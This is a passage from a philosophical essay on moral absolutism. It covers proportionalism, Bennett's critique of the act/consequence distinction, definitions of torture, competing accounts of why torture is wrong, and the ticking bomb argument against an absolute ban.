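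Proportionalists' best argument is that traditional Catholic moralists already reasoned this way about most acts. These moralists accepted that a surgeon may cut off a leg to save a patient, and that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. They treated the lost leg and the attacker's death as physical evils that needed a justification. Proportionalists ask why a few other acts should be exempt from the same reasoning.

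Bernard Hoose, a British proportionalist, pressed this point with a case about lying. An enemy soldier asks you whether your wounded friend is in your house. On the strict traditional view, you may not falsely say no, even to save your friend's life. But if you say yes and the soldier attacks him, you may use whatever force is necessary to defend him, including killing the soldier. Hoose thought it strange that you may kill a man but may not tell him a small untruth that would have made the killing unnecessary. Germain Grisez had defended the ban by saying that lies divide a person's inner and outer selves and damage real community. Hoose replied that violence does this too.

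Pope John Paul II rejected proportionalism in his encyclical *Veritatis splendor* (1993), a formal letter on the Church's teaching. He argued that an act's foreseeable consequences are among its circumstances, and that they can make an evil act less serious but cannot change its moral species. He concluded that some acts are always wrong because of their object, whatever the agent's further intentions or the circumstances. Finnis (2015) identifies this teaching about exceptionless moral norms as the encyclical's central one.

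John Paul II defines the object of an act as "the proximate end of a deliberate decision", seen from the agent's point of view. In the surgery example, the surgeon is removing a diseased leg to heal a patient and the attacker is maiming a victim, so their acts have different objects even though the cuts can look the same. The example would be a serious problem for the Pope if an object were just a physical event. Some critics did accuse the Church of using "object" in this way when it condemned sexual acts, but Crisis Magazine's *Locating Right and Wrong* replies that the encyclical expressly rules this out.

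This is a good answer about surgery, but it makes Hoose's case harder. If healing can be part of the surgeon's object, a proportionalist may ask why protecting a friend cannot be part of the object of the untruth. The Pope would have to say that deceiving the soldier is the proximate end and protecting the friend is a further one. He treats robbing someone to feed the poor this way, and the verdict there is plausible. But the encyclical gives no general method for finding where the proximate end stops, and the disputed cases depend on that.

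John Paul II also quotes a list of acts from the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of Catholic bishops that met in the 1960s. It includes genocide, slavery, deportation, mutilation, physical and mental torture, arbitrary imprisonment and degrading conditions of work. To call imprisonment "arbitrary" or working conditions "degrading" is already largely to judge them wrong, and "mutilation" has to exclude justified amputations. A proportionalist can agree that arbitrary imprisonment is always wrong and still insist on looking at the whole situation before deciding whether a particular imprisonment is arbitrary. Slavery is a better example for the Pope, since people can recognise it without first asking whether it was worthwhile.

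Proportionalists complained that their opponents misrepresented them as allowing people to break absolute norms for a good enough reason. They hold that a norm with a justified exception was never absolute. In their view, a harm with a proportionate reason is not a moral evil, so they don't think of themselves as doing moral evil for the sake of good. This answers the charge that they knowingly justify wrongdoing, but not the Pope's main objection that no proportion between good and bad effects can make certain choices right.

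Grisez and John Finnis argued that no such proportion could exist because basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure. They concluded that it makes no sense to say that one choice produces more good overall than another. Edward Vacek replied that people do compare values, or they could not say that a human being is worth more than a stone. His example shows that some comparisons are possible, but it is an easy one. Even if Grisez and Finnis are right about the hard cases, it does not follow that one may never act against a basic good. That conclusion requires their further premise that it is never reasonable to choose to damage such a good.

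John Paul II made a more practical objection, that nobody can calculate all the good and bad effects of an act. This is true, but the traditional view has a similar difficulty. The principle of double effect also requires a proportionate reason for causing a foreseen harm, so a Catholic general who bombs a weapons factory has to compare the expected good with the civilian deaths. This difficulty is a reason for humility about such judgements, but it does not by itself show that any act is wrong in every situation.

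### Bennett on acts and consequences

Absolutists say that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences, so they must distinguish an act from its consequences. Bennett (1966), in *Whatever the Consequences*, argued that this distinction does not have the moral importance they give it. In his example, a woman in labour will die unless a surgeon crushes the head of her unborn child. If he does not operate, he can deliver the child alive after her death. Absolutists say that operating would be killing an innocent human being, whereas if the surgeon refrains, the woman's death is only a consequence of what he does.

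Bennett agreed that this is the correct way to describe the case. He then asked what makes it correct, and found six things that can affect whether a result counts as part of an act:

- whether the agent expects the result;
- how inevitable it is;
- whether the agent acts for the sake of it;
- whether the speaker already disapproves of what the agent did;
- how immediately it follows from the agent's movements;
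- whether the agent does something or merely refrains.

Expectation, inevitability and aim matter morally, but Bennett thought they were the same on both sides of this case. Whether or not the surgeon operates, a death is certain, and he expects it but does not want it. The absolutist can't appeal to prior disapproval, as when someone calls a killing murder because they have already condemned it, since that would assume the conclusion. That leaves only immediacy and the difference between acting and refraining. Bennett saw no moral importance in one death following more quickly or through a simpler chain of causes.

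Bennett explained the difference between acting and refraining by counting the ways a person could have moved. If the surgeon kills the child, relatively few of the other movements he could have made would also have led to its death. If he lets the woman die, almost all of the other movements he could have made would have led to hers. Bennett argued that this difference has no moral significance. If we condemned a man for killing someone in the only way available, and then learned that he could have done it in five ways, we would not condemn him any less. Bennett thought that moving from killing to letting die was just a much longer series of such increases in the number of ways.

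In *Positive and Negative Relevance*, Bennett later reported that the chief criticism of this account was that it allows a person to bring something about actively by keeping still. For example, if a bomb will explode unless someone in the room moves, almost anything a man there could do other than sit motionless would prevent the explosion. If he sits motionless, then on Bennett's account he seems to kill, not merely to let die. Bennett reworked the analysis in response. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, instead challenged the moral conclusion, using people's rights to defend the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. If Quinn is right, the line between acting and refraining matters, but harmful action may still be justifiable.

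Bennett also considered the reply that people need simple rules because they reason badly under pressure. He imagined a surgeon who normally follows the rule against killing innocent people, but has written a more specific rule for this kind of birth. It allows him to kill a child with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, except where the mother will die within a month anyway or certain other conditions hold. One may dislike this rule, but he settled it in advance and it protects him from temptation just as a general rule would. The need for rules therefore does not show that they must be short.

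The most promising reply to Bennett is that people intend their means as well as their ultimate goals. Bennett says that the surgeon does not aim at the child's death, but the surgeon does crush the child's head as a means of saving the woman. Catholic writers relied on this principle when they allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's womb, foreseeing that the fetus would die, but not to crush its head. However, the child's death is not the surgeon's means, because he only needs to make the head smaller, and his plan would have worked just as well if the child had somehow survived. To count this as intentional killing, an absolutist has to say that crushing a head and causing death are too closely connected for anyone to intend only the first. That is plausible, but the absolutist then has to explain what determines how close the connection must be, which raises the problem of description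 again.

The reply works better for Anscombe's case of the government that must execute an innocent man to prevent a hydrogen bomb war. The enemy demands his death, so the plan would fail if he survived. A government that refuses does not aim at anybody's death, even if it expects the war. The two options therefore differ in aim, and Bennett accepted that this kind of difference is morally significant. He claimed that his argument worked equally well against any principle that forbids an act whatever the consequences, but that seems to be false of principles about acts that include an intention, as torture does. Bennett could still grant that the government would be aiming at an innocent man's death, and ask why that should settle the question when the alternative is a nuclear war.

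## What torture is and what may make it wrong in itself

An absolutist about torture needs a definition that people can apply without first deciding whether a prisoner's treatment was justified. The definition must also exclude acts that are sometimes permissible, such as painful surgery, or the prohibition would be plainly false. The standard legal definition is in Article 1 of the United Nations Convention against Torture (1984), and philosophers have proposed several others.

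### The definition in Article 1

Under Article 1, an act is torture if it meets four conditions:

- Severity: the act causes severe pain or suffering, physical or mental.
- Intention: somebody inflicts the pain or suffering intentionally.
- Purpose: the aim is something like getting information or a confession from the victim or a third person, punishing the victim for what either of them did or may have done, or intimidating or coercing either of them. Any reason based on discrimination also counts.
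- Official involvement: a public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, inflicts the suffering, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it.

A final sentence excludes pain or suffering "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions".

Severity seems to matter most in practice. Muntean, in a dissertation on interrogation, found that courts treat purpose and intention as secondary. Severity is also the easiest condition to manipulate. In the Bybee memo of 2002, the US Justice Department advised that physical pain had to be as intense as the pain of organ failure or even death to count as torture. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, calls this standard preposterous.

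The condition about officials makes less sense in ethics than in a treaty, which governments sign partly to restrain their own staff. A kidnapper who burns a hostage to get the code to a safe is not torturing her under Article 1 unless an official is somehow involved, but she suffers the same wrong as a prisoner the police burn. The listed purposes are also too narrow for ethics. The words "such purposes as" leave the list open, but hurting someone purely for enjoyment is not much like anything on it.

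Excluding lawful sanctions keeps the ordinary misery of a prison sentence from counting as torture. But if "lawful" meant lawful under domestic law, a government could stop flogging from counting as torture by passing a statute. The encyclopedia article *United Nations Convention against Torture* notes this risk and reports that most interpreters take the clause to cover only sanctions that international law authorises. An absolutist has to reject the domestic reading, because absolutists hold that whether torture is wrong does not depend on circumstances such as local statutes.

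### A philosophical definition

Seumas Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, first defines torture as the intentional infliction of extreme physical suffering on a defenceless person who does not consent, then refines the definition by looking for counterexamples. A police officer who uses an electric cattle prod to control a crowd is not torturing anyone, because people in the crowd can run away or fight back. The officer would be torturing someone if he tied that person to a chair and used the prod repeatedly.

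Miller thinks this definition is still too broad. Suppose a woman bites the face of a man who is raping her, and he can do nothing about the pain until he stops. She is defending herself, not torturing him. Miller therefore adds that torture uses suffering to substantially curtail the victim's autonomy, meaning his control over his own decisions. It's doubtful that this excludes the woman, since she uses pain to stop the man from doing what he has chosen to do. Miller's last condition, that torture generally aims to break the victim's will, does more to exclude her, because she only wants the man to get off her.

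Torture can fail in its aim of breaking the victim's will. Australian police beat the criminal James Finch badly, and he still refused to talk. Miller also says only that torture has this aim "in general", which is a claim about the practice, not every instance of it. A sadist may not care whether his victim's will breaks, so the condition can't settle every case.

Miller's definition mentions only physical suffering, whereas Article 1 includes mental suffering. The philosopher Michael Davis defends the narrower view with an example. A man hears interrogators torturing his friend in the next room, and suffers terribly. If the interrogators were only pretending, he would suffer just as much, but they would not be torturing the friend, and Davis concludes that they would not be torturing the listener either. This is not convincing, because a mock execution is also a pretence. Miller accepts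 that it is probably torture to stage a mock execution, or to cover a bound man with rats when he has an extreme phobia of them, and he grants that his definition needs extending. He thinks suffering over someone else's pain is usually easier to resist, except perhaps for a parent who has to hear their child suffer.

Legal definitions of mental torture also differ. Luban and Shue, in *Mental Torture*, criticise US law for narrowing the Convention's definition. Both prohibit inflicting severe mental pain or suffering, but US law counts only prolonged mental harm from a short list of causes. A prisoner who suffers terribly but recovers quickly may therefore not count as a victim of mental torture.

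Neither Article 1 nor Miller's definition contains a moral verdict. We can tell whether an officer burned a bound man to make him talk without knowing whether the officer should have done it, how many lives were at stake or what the man had done. Applying "severe" and "consent" does take judgement, particularly if someone consented under pressure, but not judgement about whether the act was justified. "Torture is always wrong" is therefore a substantive claim under either definition, unlike "murder is always wrong", which is true by definition if "murder" means wrongful killing.

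### Surgery, consent and sleep

The two definitions mostly agree about difficult cases, though not always for the same reasons.

| Case | Article 1 | Miller's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A climber cuts off his companion's trapped arm without anaesthetic to save his life. | Not torture. The pain is not intended and the purpose is rescue. | Not torture. The companion consents and nobody is trying to break his will. |
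| A soldier volunteers for a course in which army instructors hurt him severely to make him reveal a password. | Apparently torture, since Article 1 does not mention consent. | Not torture, because he consents. |
| Guards keep a prisoner awake for a week to make him talk. | Torture, if the suffering is severe. | Torture. Exhaustion can be extreme physical suffering even without pain. |

Miller's explanation of the first case relies partly on consent. But even if the trapped climber were delirious and begged his friend to stop, the friend wouldn't be torturing him. The friend would use an anaesthetic if he had one, and the amputation would work just as well with it. But an interrogator's plan would fail if the prisoner felt nothing.

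Consent matters more in the second case. It is also why David Luban, in *Liberalism Torture and the Ticking Bomb*, distinguishes consensual sadism in the bedroom from the torture that liberal societies condemn. But the soldier's consent has to last. If he asks to leave the course and the instructors tie him down and continue, they are torturing him under either definition.

Sleep deprivation raises a problem about which act to judge. One bad night is not torture, and no particular hour turns a series of bad nights into torture. Christopher Tollefsen, writing in Public Discourse in 2009, noticed the same problem with the "enhanced interrogation" that the United States used after the attacks of September 2001. He thought that an interrogator could use any one of the techniques by itself, except perhaps waterboarding, without trying to break a prisoner down. But if interrogators keep a man naked,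 shackled and awake with cold water and noise, slap him, and waterboard him repeatedly for weeks, they are pretty clearly trying to break him down. The particular act to judge is the whole course of treatment, because an interrogator who considered each hour separately might never find any torture.

### Suffering and defencelessness

The simplest explanation of why torture is wrong is that it hurts very badly. Extreme suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it, and torturers cause it on purpose. This explanation supports the ground claim, since the suffering is part of what torture is and not a side effect. It also supports the constant-reason claim, unless Dancy is right that pain sometimes counts for nothing. And it explains why torturing a dog is wrong, which is harder to explain with theories about rational choice.

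The amount of suffering torture causes cannot easily justify an absolute prohibition. Pruss (2009), who thinks torture is always wrong, argues that if harm to the victim were the reason, any more harmful act would also be wrong whatever its benefits. Death is usually a greater harm than a few minutes of torture, so killing would always be wrong too, even in self-defence.

McMahan also objects that an absolutist has to say how severe pain must be before it counts as torture, since twisting someone's arm to hurt him cannot be absolutely wrong. Inflicting pain slightly below that level may then be justifiable, while inflicting slightly more never is. McMahan doubts that anyone can explain how such a small difference could matter so much. A legislature can reply that the law needs a line somewhere, but someone who thinks that acts above the line are wrong in themselves cannot. A better reply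 for the absolutist is that torture differs from other ways of hurting people in kind, not just in degree.

Henry Shue argued in 1978 that torture differs from combat because it is an assault on the defenceless. Soldiers in battle can fight back, and they usually stop being legitimate targets when they surrender. A torturer attacks someone who has already lost any means of defence. *Pain and Powerlessness* bases a definition of torture on a similar idea, that torturers use pain to display their absolute mastery and the victim's absolute helplessness.

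Shue's account explains why an army may shoot an enemy soldier but may not torture him once he is captured. But soldiers also attack people who cannot defend themselves. Pomona College's *Shue on Torture*, a set of class notes, points out that surprise attacks are legitimate because they deal with threats. If a soldier may bomb a barracks while the enemy is asleep, whether people are a threat seems to matter more than whether they can defend themselves. A prisoner falls in between, since he is not a threat himself but may be part of a plan that threatens others.

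Another objection, that a prisoner has a kind of defence because he can end the torture by talking, applies only to prisoners who know something. Even they have to rely on their torturers to believe them and stop. Jean Améry, whom the Nazis tortured at Breendonk in Belgium, wrote that he couldn't have told them what they wanted because he knew only his comrades' aliases. Reed College's *Whom Do You Trust?* quotes his description of a tortured person as "only a body, and nothing else besides that."

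Shue's point is a good reason against every act of torture if the definition of torture includes defencelessness, as Miller's does. But it does not make the prohibition absolute, as Shue recognised.

### Turning a person against himself

David Sussman proposed a different explanation in a 2005 article. Torture, he wrote, forces the victim "into the position of colluding against himself through his own affects and emotions", as *What makes torture wrong, according to David Sussman?* (2010) quotes him. The argument has roughly three steps:

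1. A person's feelings and bodily responses belong to him and are part of how he acts.
2. A torturer uses them to press his own demands, so the victim experiences himself as helpless and also as taking part in his own violation.
3. Turning someone's agency against him in this way mocks his standing as a person who governs himself, which is worse than merely injuring or overpowering him.

This account explains how torture differs from other pain that is just as severe. A man with kidney stones may be in as much pain as a torture victim, but his pain puts no pressure on him to betray his friends. The account also explains why someone who gives in under torture may be ashamed, even though nobody could reasonably blame him.

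Sussman's account may not cover all torture. He describes a victim whose whole perspective belongs to the torturer, so that she cares only about pleasing the torturer. Miller replies that this happens to Winston Smith in George Orwell's *1984*, but not to prisoners like Finch who hold out. Sussman could answer that Finch still felt his own pain as pressure to talk, even though he resisted it. This answer does not cover cases where the torturer demands nothing from the victim. McMahan gives the examples of torture as punishment and torture to intimidate other people, and concludes that perhaps only interrogational torture has the feature Sussman describes. If so, Sussman's account supports the ground claim for interrogational torture but does not establish a constant reason that applies to every kind of torture.

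Sussman does not say whether torture is absolutely prohibited. McMahan considers an intermediate position that Sussman's account might support. On this position, a large enough emergency could override the right not to be tortured, but nobody could forfeit that right. Torture would then always wrong its victim, even when it was the lesser evil.

McMahan rejects this position. Suppose a man has planted a bomb and refuses to say where it is, although he could avoid torture by doing what he ought to do anyway. McMahan thinks that if torture is necessary and proportionate, the man has made himself liable to it, and torturing him would not violate his rights. McMahan adds that a Kantian like Sussman should take people's responsibility for their choices seriously.

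McMahan's claim does not rule out a constant reason against torture, because it does not imply that the victim's guilt removes every objection. He says that the torture must be necessary, so if a threat of prison would work equally well, the police must use the threat. That requirement makes little sense unless the man's suffering still counts against torturing him. At most, McMahan shows that the remaining objection need not be that torture violates the man's rights.

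Patrick Lee and Tollefsen, who belong to the same tradition as Grisez and Finnis, go further than Sussman and defend an absolute prohibition on torture. In a short version of his argument in Public Discourse, Tollefsen says that life and health are basic human goods that nobody should ever intend to damage, although it can be permissible to cause such damage as a side effect. He counts "personal integrity" as part of health, meaning the psychological capacities that allow someone to control his emotions, judgements and choices. Torture, he argues, is intentional damage to a person's bodily or personal integrity, so it is always wrong.

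On this view, interrogators can torture a man without leaving a mark on him. Lee's examples are mock executions and prolonged sleep deprivation combined with drugs. The victim's guilt makes no difference, since health is as much a good for a terrorist as for anyone else. A full recovery doesn't excuse the damage either.

The argument depends on the premise that one may never intend such damage, which many people will reject. Tollefsen accepts that it rules out capital punishment and mercy killing, but it would also rule out breaking a kidnapper's finger to make him let go of a child, which is harder to accept. His definition also places the wrong in the damage rather than the pain. An interrogator might give a prisoner a reason to talk by using a machine that causes agony for ten seconds and leaves his body and mind exactly as they were. To count this as torture, Tollefsen would have to say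 that the agony is itself damage to health. He might well say so, but he also allows interrogators to use some discomfort as an incentive. He then needs a line between discomfort and damage, so McMahan's problem returns.

### The torturer

Kramer (2014), in *Torture and Moral Integrity*, also takes an absolutist position, but he emphasises what torture does to the torturer. On his view, somebody who deliberately causes agony to control another person compromises his own moral integrity, whatever he hopes to achieve. This explains why torture seems wrong even when the torturer has good motives. An officer who tortures a man to save a child may be braver and kinder than most people, and still be troubled by what he did.

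This may get the order of explanation wrong. Torture seems to corrupt the torturer because of what he does to the victim, so the explanation should start with the effect on the victim. McMahan makes a related complaint about Ben Juratowitch, another absolutist, who argued that torture undermines the torturer's humanity. McMahan thinks that such notions remain unexplained and cannot support the argument. Kramer can partly answer these objections if controlling someone through agony expresses an attitude that is bad in itself, as malice is. But a torturer's integrity still seems a strange reason to let somebody else die.

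Kramer's absolutism is also weaker than it sounds. He calls an act strongly permissible only if it breaches no duty at all, and weakly permissible if it breaches no duty that outranks every competing duty. When he calls an act impermissible, he normally means that it is not strongly permissible, so even the best available option can be impermissible. The man in Ross's example who breaks a promise to a friend in order to help accident victims acts impermissibly in this sense, and owes the friend at least an apology.

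In the notation used for the car, P(s) contains the acts that are permissible in the weak sense, so an act can be in P(s) even if an outweighed objection to it remains. Kramer's claim that torture is always wrong therefore does not by itself keep torture out of P(s). But the claim is stronger than the claim that there is always some reason against torture. In Kramer's example, Frank hits Edward to fend off a serious and unprovoked attack. Edward's pain is a reason against hitting him, but Frank has no duty at all to refrain and owes no apology. Torture, on Kramer's view, always breaches a real duty.

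In *Because It Is Wrong*, Charles Fried and his son Gregory defend a prohibition on torture that is absolute in the full sense. Charles Fried explains in *Heaven* why nobody can weigh benefits against the ban. He compares moral constraints to a frame and the goods that people pursue to the picture inside it, and holds that people compare consequences only within the frame. So one may not torture a member of a torture ring to find his accomplices, even if doing so would reduce the total amount of torture, because the prohibition is on becoming a torturer rather than on allowing too much torture to exist.

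The frame explains what an absolute prohibition is like, but not why torture should be absolutely prohibited. Fried's reason is that people, and the things they pursue, are valuable because people can choose their ends. Torture aims to overwhelm that ability with pain. The victim can still speak and make decisions, but the pain determines what he says and decides. Fried distinguishes this from making someone an offer he can't refuse, which still relies on his capacity to choose.

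The distinction between overwhelming a choice and influencing it is less clear in practice. Miller observes that torture in its early stages may work like ordinary coercion, because the prisoner can still decide whether talking is worth it. If an interrogator wants him to make that decision, Fried's reason does not obviously apply, even when the interrogator uses electric shocks.

Fried also asks what kind of nation would be left if it survived by torture, though he admits that this is evocative but "not quite an argument". In 1978 he wrote that a catastrophe might suspend the ordinary categories of right and wrong, and he now thinks he was mistaken. His change of mind suggests that the idea of a frame is compatible with either answer, though it isn't evidence against his new view. Someone can accept that constraints are not weighed like other evils and still think that they stop applying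 in a catastrophe.

### Torture and killing

Moshe Halbertal objected to Fried that the victim is still alive when the torture is over. Most people would rather suffer an hour of torture than die. Yet many people who would ban torture without exception accept killing in self-defence or in a just war. Fried notes that the Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863, allowed soldiers to kill armed enemies when military necessity required it, but did not allow them to torture anyone for a confession.

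Some writers deny that killing is worse than torture. Davis thinks that torture is the greater evil, and Sussman reports that people have a stronger presumption against torture than against homicide. Miller argues more cautiously that neither is always worse. Being tortured for an hour is probably worse than not being alive for that hour, but the torture victim may go on to have a long and happy life, which a dead person cannot. However, torture can also last for years or destroy someone's mind.

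Miller uses this comparison to argue against absolutism. If killing is sometimes permissible, and sometimes worse than torture, it is hard to see how torture could never be permissible. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On the Ethics of Torture* attributes a similar challenge to the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, who asks why, if people may use lethal force in self-defence, interrogators may not torture a kidnapper to save a child.

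The comparison is not quite fair, because "killing" is a much broader description than "torture". It covers shooting an attacker, bombing a factory and executing a prisoner, whereas "torture", on Miller's definition, covers only what people do to the defenceless. Killing is better compared with causing severe pain, which hardly anyone thinks is always wrong. The woman who bit her attacker, for example, did nothing wrong. The killing that best matches torture is something like killing a helpless captive, and some absolutists prohibit that too. Fried's own list of absolute wrongs includes the judicial killing of an innocent person.

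McMahan tests whether pain itself makes the difference by imagining a woman who has a device that can cause disabling agony from a distance, and who sees a man about to kill a child. She could stop him by killing him or by keeping him in agony for a quarter of an hour while the child escaped. McMahan calls the second option purely defensive torture, and thinks it would be better than killing the man. If he is right to call it torture, it is a counterexample to an absolute prohibition on torture. An absolutist could use Miller's definition to dispute that label, because the woman wants to disable the man, not to break his will. Either way, the example makes it hard to claim that inflicting agony is always worse than killing.

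A better explanation of the asymmetry is that killing in self-defence removes a threat, whereas interrogational torture uses the victim as a tool. The defender would be just as safe if the attacker had never existed, but the interrogator needs his prisoner. McMahan agrees that this difference matters when the victim is innocent, but doubts that it rules out torturing the guilty. Suppose a man has given someone a slow poison and is keeping the only antidote from her. If she kills him to get it, she seems to be defending herself, even though he is now only refusing to help. McMahan thinks that a person responsible for a threat may also be liable to interrogational torture, at least if it would harm him less than death.

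An absolutist therefore has to claim that guilt can remove a person's protection against being killed but not against being tortured. This isn't absurd, since few people would say that a rapist makes himself liable to be raped, even if that would stop his next crime. McMahan believes that people can deserve to suffer, but he does not think that anyone can deserve to be tortured, and he admits that he has no principled account of where deserved suffering should stop. He limits what guilt can justify as punishment, but he does not apply the same limit when torturing the guilty person would protect somebody else.

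## The ticking bomb argument against an absolute ban on torture

In the ticking bomb case, police have captured a man who planted a bomb in a city. It will soon explode and kill many people, he refuses to say where it is, and the police cannot find it in time unless they torture him. Most people who hear this story think the police would be permitted to torture him. If they are right, torture is not absolutely prohibited.

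An early version of the argument comes from Michael Walzer's 1973 article "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands", which McMahan quotes in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around a city, set to go off within twenty-four hours. A political leader must decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where some of the bombs are. Later writers replaced the bombs with a single nuclear bomb, and stipulated that the prisoner certainly planted it and that only torture would make him talk.

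Mayerfeld, who opposes torture, thinks the ticking bomb argument has persuaded a large part of the voting public and of policymakers. The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz reported in 2002 that when he asked many audiences whether they would support nonlethal torture in a ticking bomb case, nearly everyone raised a hand. Luban, who quotes him in *Liberalism Torture and the Ticking Bomb*, also cites a November 2001 survey in which only 32 per cent of Americans favoured torturing terror suspects. Dershowitz's audiences were not a random sample, but the details of the bomb story probably explain much of the difference.

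### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There is a possible situation, b, in which a prisoner has planted a bomb that will kill many innocent people, and torturing him is the only way to save them.
2. In b, it is permissible to torture him.
3. If it is permissible to torture someone in any possible situation, torture is not absolutely prohibited.
4. Therefore, torture is not absolutely prohibited.

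The third premise follows from the definition of an absolute prohibition, which requires that no act of torture be in P(s) for any s. One counterexample, however rare or strange, is therefore enough to refute the claim that torture is absolutely prohibited.

People often state the second premise too loosely. *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* (2010) describes a common version, which says that of course you would torture the prisoner, so it cannot be true that you would never torture anyone. But what someone would do in an emergency is different from what they may do. A mother might kill a stranger to get a kidney for her child, but that would not make the killing permissible. The second premise therefore has to be about whether torturing the prisoner is permissible.

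### What the argument would refute

If the argument is sound, it refutes the absolute prohibition but not the other two claims about torture. Torture could still be wrong because of what it is, and there could still be a reason against every act of torture, including the one in the ticking bomb case. Walzer's leader orders the torture while believing that torture is abominable "not just sometimes, but always".

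An absolutist could also retreat to a ban on torturing the innocent, which the argument does not refute because the prisoner in b is guilty. In Gutting and McMahan's *Can Torture Ever Be Moral?* (2015), a newspaper interview, McMahan says that torturing the terrorist to find the bomb would be quite different from torturing the terrorist's child to get the same information. To refute the narrower ban, we would need a case in which the terrorist can withstand any pain of his own but would talk to spare his child, and fewer people would presumably have raised their hands if Dershowitz had asked about that case.

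McMahan thinks absolutism about torture goes wrong mainly by ignoring guilt and innocence. He cites Anscombe, who believed that intentionally killing innocent people is absolutely prohibited but despised pacifism for treating all killing alike. Her example shows that an absolutist can take guilt into account, but not that guilt matters in the same way for torture as for killing.

### Idealised cases and real prisoners

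Henry Shue warned in 1978 that artificial cases may make bad ethics, as hard cases make bad law. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he argued that the ticking bomb case misleads people in two ways. It idealises by adding convenient features, such as that the torturers have the right man and he quickly tells the truth. It also leaves out inconvenient facts, such as that a government needs an organisation of trained torturers if it wants anybody to be good at torture when the emergency comes.

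Luban makes a similar objection. In the story, the officials know that there is a bomb and that they have the man who planted it. Real officials are more likely to suspect a plot and to be holding someone who may know something about it. They then have to decide how long to torture him, and how many other people to torture if he turns out to know nothing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the stipulations matter. Suppose torture saves the city only if four conditions hold. The middle column gives the chance of each condition, given that the ones above it hold.

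| Condition | Chance | Chance that all conditions so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| The police have the right person. | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| He knows where the bomb is. | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| He tells the truth under torture. | 0.4 | 0.224 |
| The police reach the bomb in time. | 0.5 | 0.112 |

None of these numbers is especially pessimistic, but together they imply that torture has only about an 11 per cent chance of success. If police tortured a prisoner in each of a hundred such cases, they would find about eleven bombs in time and torture about twenty people who had nothing to do with the plot. Ordinary questioning might also have found some of those eleven bombs. If it would have found six, torture would have led police to only about five more.

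In b the chance of success is 1 by stipulation, so these odds do not refute the second premise. Nor do they show that torture would be wrong in a realistic case. An 11 per cent chance of saving a thousand people would save 112 lives on average, and a consequentialist might think that enough to justify torture. The calculation is a better objection to people who use b as a guide to what police should do, because they apply a verdict about a case where torture is certain to work to cases where it usually fails.

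In *Torture – The Case for Dirty Harry and against Alan Dershowitz*, Steinhoff (2006) denies that long odds matter much even in practice. He imagines an innocent man under fire whose only weapon is a very poor gun. Nearly every shot will cause the attacker unbearable pain, but only after ten seconds, which is too late to help. Only one shot in a million will stop the attacker at once. Steinhoff sees no reason for the innocent man to give up even this tiny chance for the attacker's benefit, and he thinks the same is true of torturing a terrorist.

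This is a fairly good reply to doubts about whether torture will work, but the man with the gun can see who is shooting at him, whereas the police in the calculation have a one in five chance of torturing the wrong person. McMahan observes that some uncertainties are morally worse than others. If agents torture a known terrorist leader over an attack that turns out not to exist, they have wronged him, but his own past conduct made their suspicion reasonable and he may be in no position to complain. They do a much graver wrong to an innocent person they mistake for a terrorist. McMahan adds that people who kill in self-defence or in war also risk killing someone who is not liable to be killed. The risk is usually greater with torture, but he thinks this is a difference of degree.

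Some opponents of torture accept that it would be justified in a ticking bomb case but deny that anyone will ever face one. Michael Davis holds that torture is absolutely wrong "for all practical purposes", because no real emergency ever has justified it or ever will. Miller replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Davis needs to say how strong the objection to torture is. If only saving a million lives would outweigh it, the prediction that this will never happen is plausible, but it is harder to believe that saving ten thousand would not be enough. A threshold of ten lives is more plausible morally, but it makes the prediction less plausible.

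Miller also describes a case that he says really happened, which he got from John Blackler, a former police officer in New South Wales. On a very hot day, a man stole a car from a petrol station with a three-year-old boy asleep on the back seat, then abandoned it. Police caught him with property from the car in his pockets. They told him that the child would be dead or brain-damaged within another twenty minutes, offered him a lesser charge and threatened him with manslaughter, but he kept denying that he had taken the car. They beat him until he told them where the car was, and the boy was found alive but dehydrated and too weak to cry.

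The odds in this case were much better than in the calculation. The police had good evidence that they had the right man, he must have known where he left the car, and they could check his answer within minutes. It is less clear that they tortured him. He fought back at first, so he was not defenceless on Miller's definition until near the end, when he was on his hands and knees and the officers were evidently ready to continue. The story is also one policeman's account. The officers left the beating out of their statements, and that kind of omission makes it hard to know how often such beatings happen or work. But if the account is even roughly accurate, it counts against Davis's prediction.

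### Refusing the verdict

An absolutist can accept that b is possible and still say that the police may not torture the prisoner. On this view, if the bomb goes off, the bomber will be responsible for the deaths, and the police will be responsible only for refusing to do something terrible. The police can still search for the bomb, evacuate people and question the prisoner for as long as there is time.

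McMahan points out in his interview with Gutting that an absolutist has to say torture is wrong even if torturing one guilty man would prevent a billion murders. Most people can't believe that, and this is the main evidence for the second premise. Absolutists may reply that intuitions about b are unreliable, because we have no experience of situations in which anyone is certain of so much. They can also ask defenders of the argument whether they would torture the terrorist's child to prevent the billion murders. Anyone who says no is an absolutist about something, and has to explain why refusing is reasonable in that case but absurd in b.

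Albie Sachs, whom the South African security police tortured under apartheid, rejects imaginary cases. He told one conference that he could not attend its sessions because it would be "horrific" to discuss torture by making up situations. There was no bomb in his own case, and he thinks the same is true of nearly all torture. McMahan answers that Sachs's account moves us because an unjust regime was torturing an innocent man, not because it really happened. He asks us to imagine that the victim was one of the regime's jailers, and that someone beat him to find the keys to cells where prisoners were being tortured. As McMahan says, this changes our sympathies. He admits that the beating might still be wrong, but someone would have to argue for this instead of relying on the reader's emotions.

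### Torture as defence against a liable attacker

If absolutists are wrong about the ticking bomb case, McMahan thinks it is because the prisoner is liable to be tortured, meaning that he has forfeited his right not to be. He rejects the more obvious explanation, that thousands of deaths are much worse than one man's pain, and changes the example to show why. Suppose the prisoner has no bomb, but has ordered his men to torture one innocent person at a secret location. His captors can rescue her only by torturing him, and they would have to hurt him more than his men will hurt her. McMahan thinks that torturing him could still be permissible, although it would increase the total suffering. The prisoner has made it unavoidable that somebody will suffer, so it is fairer that he should be the one.

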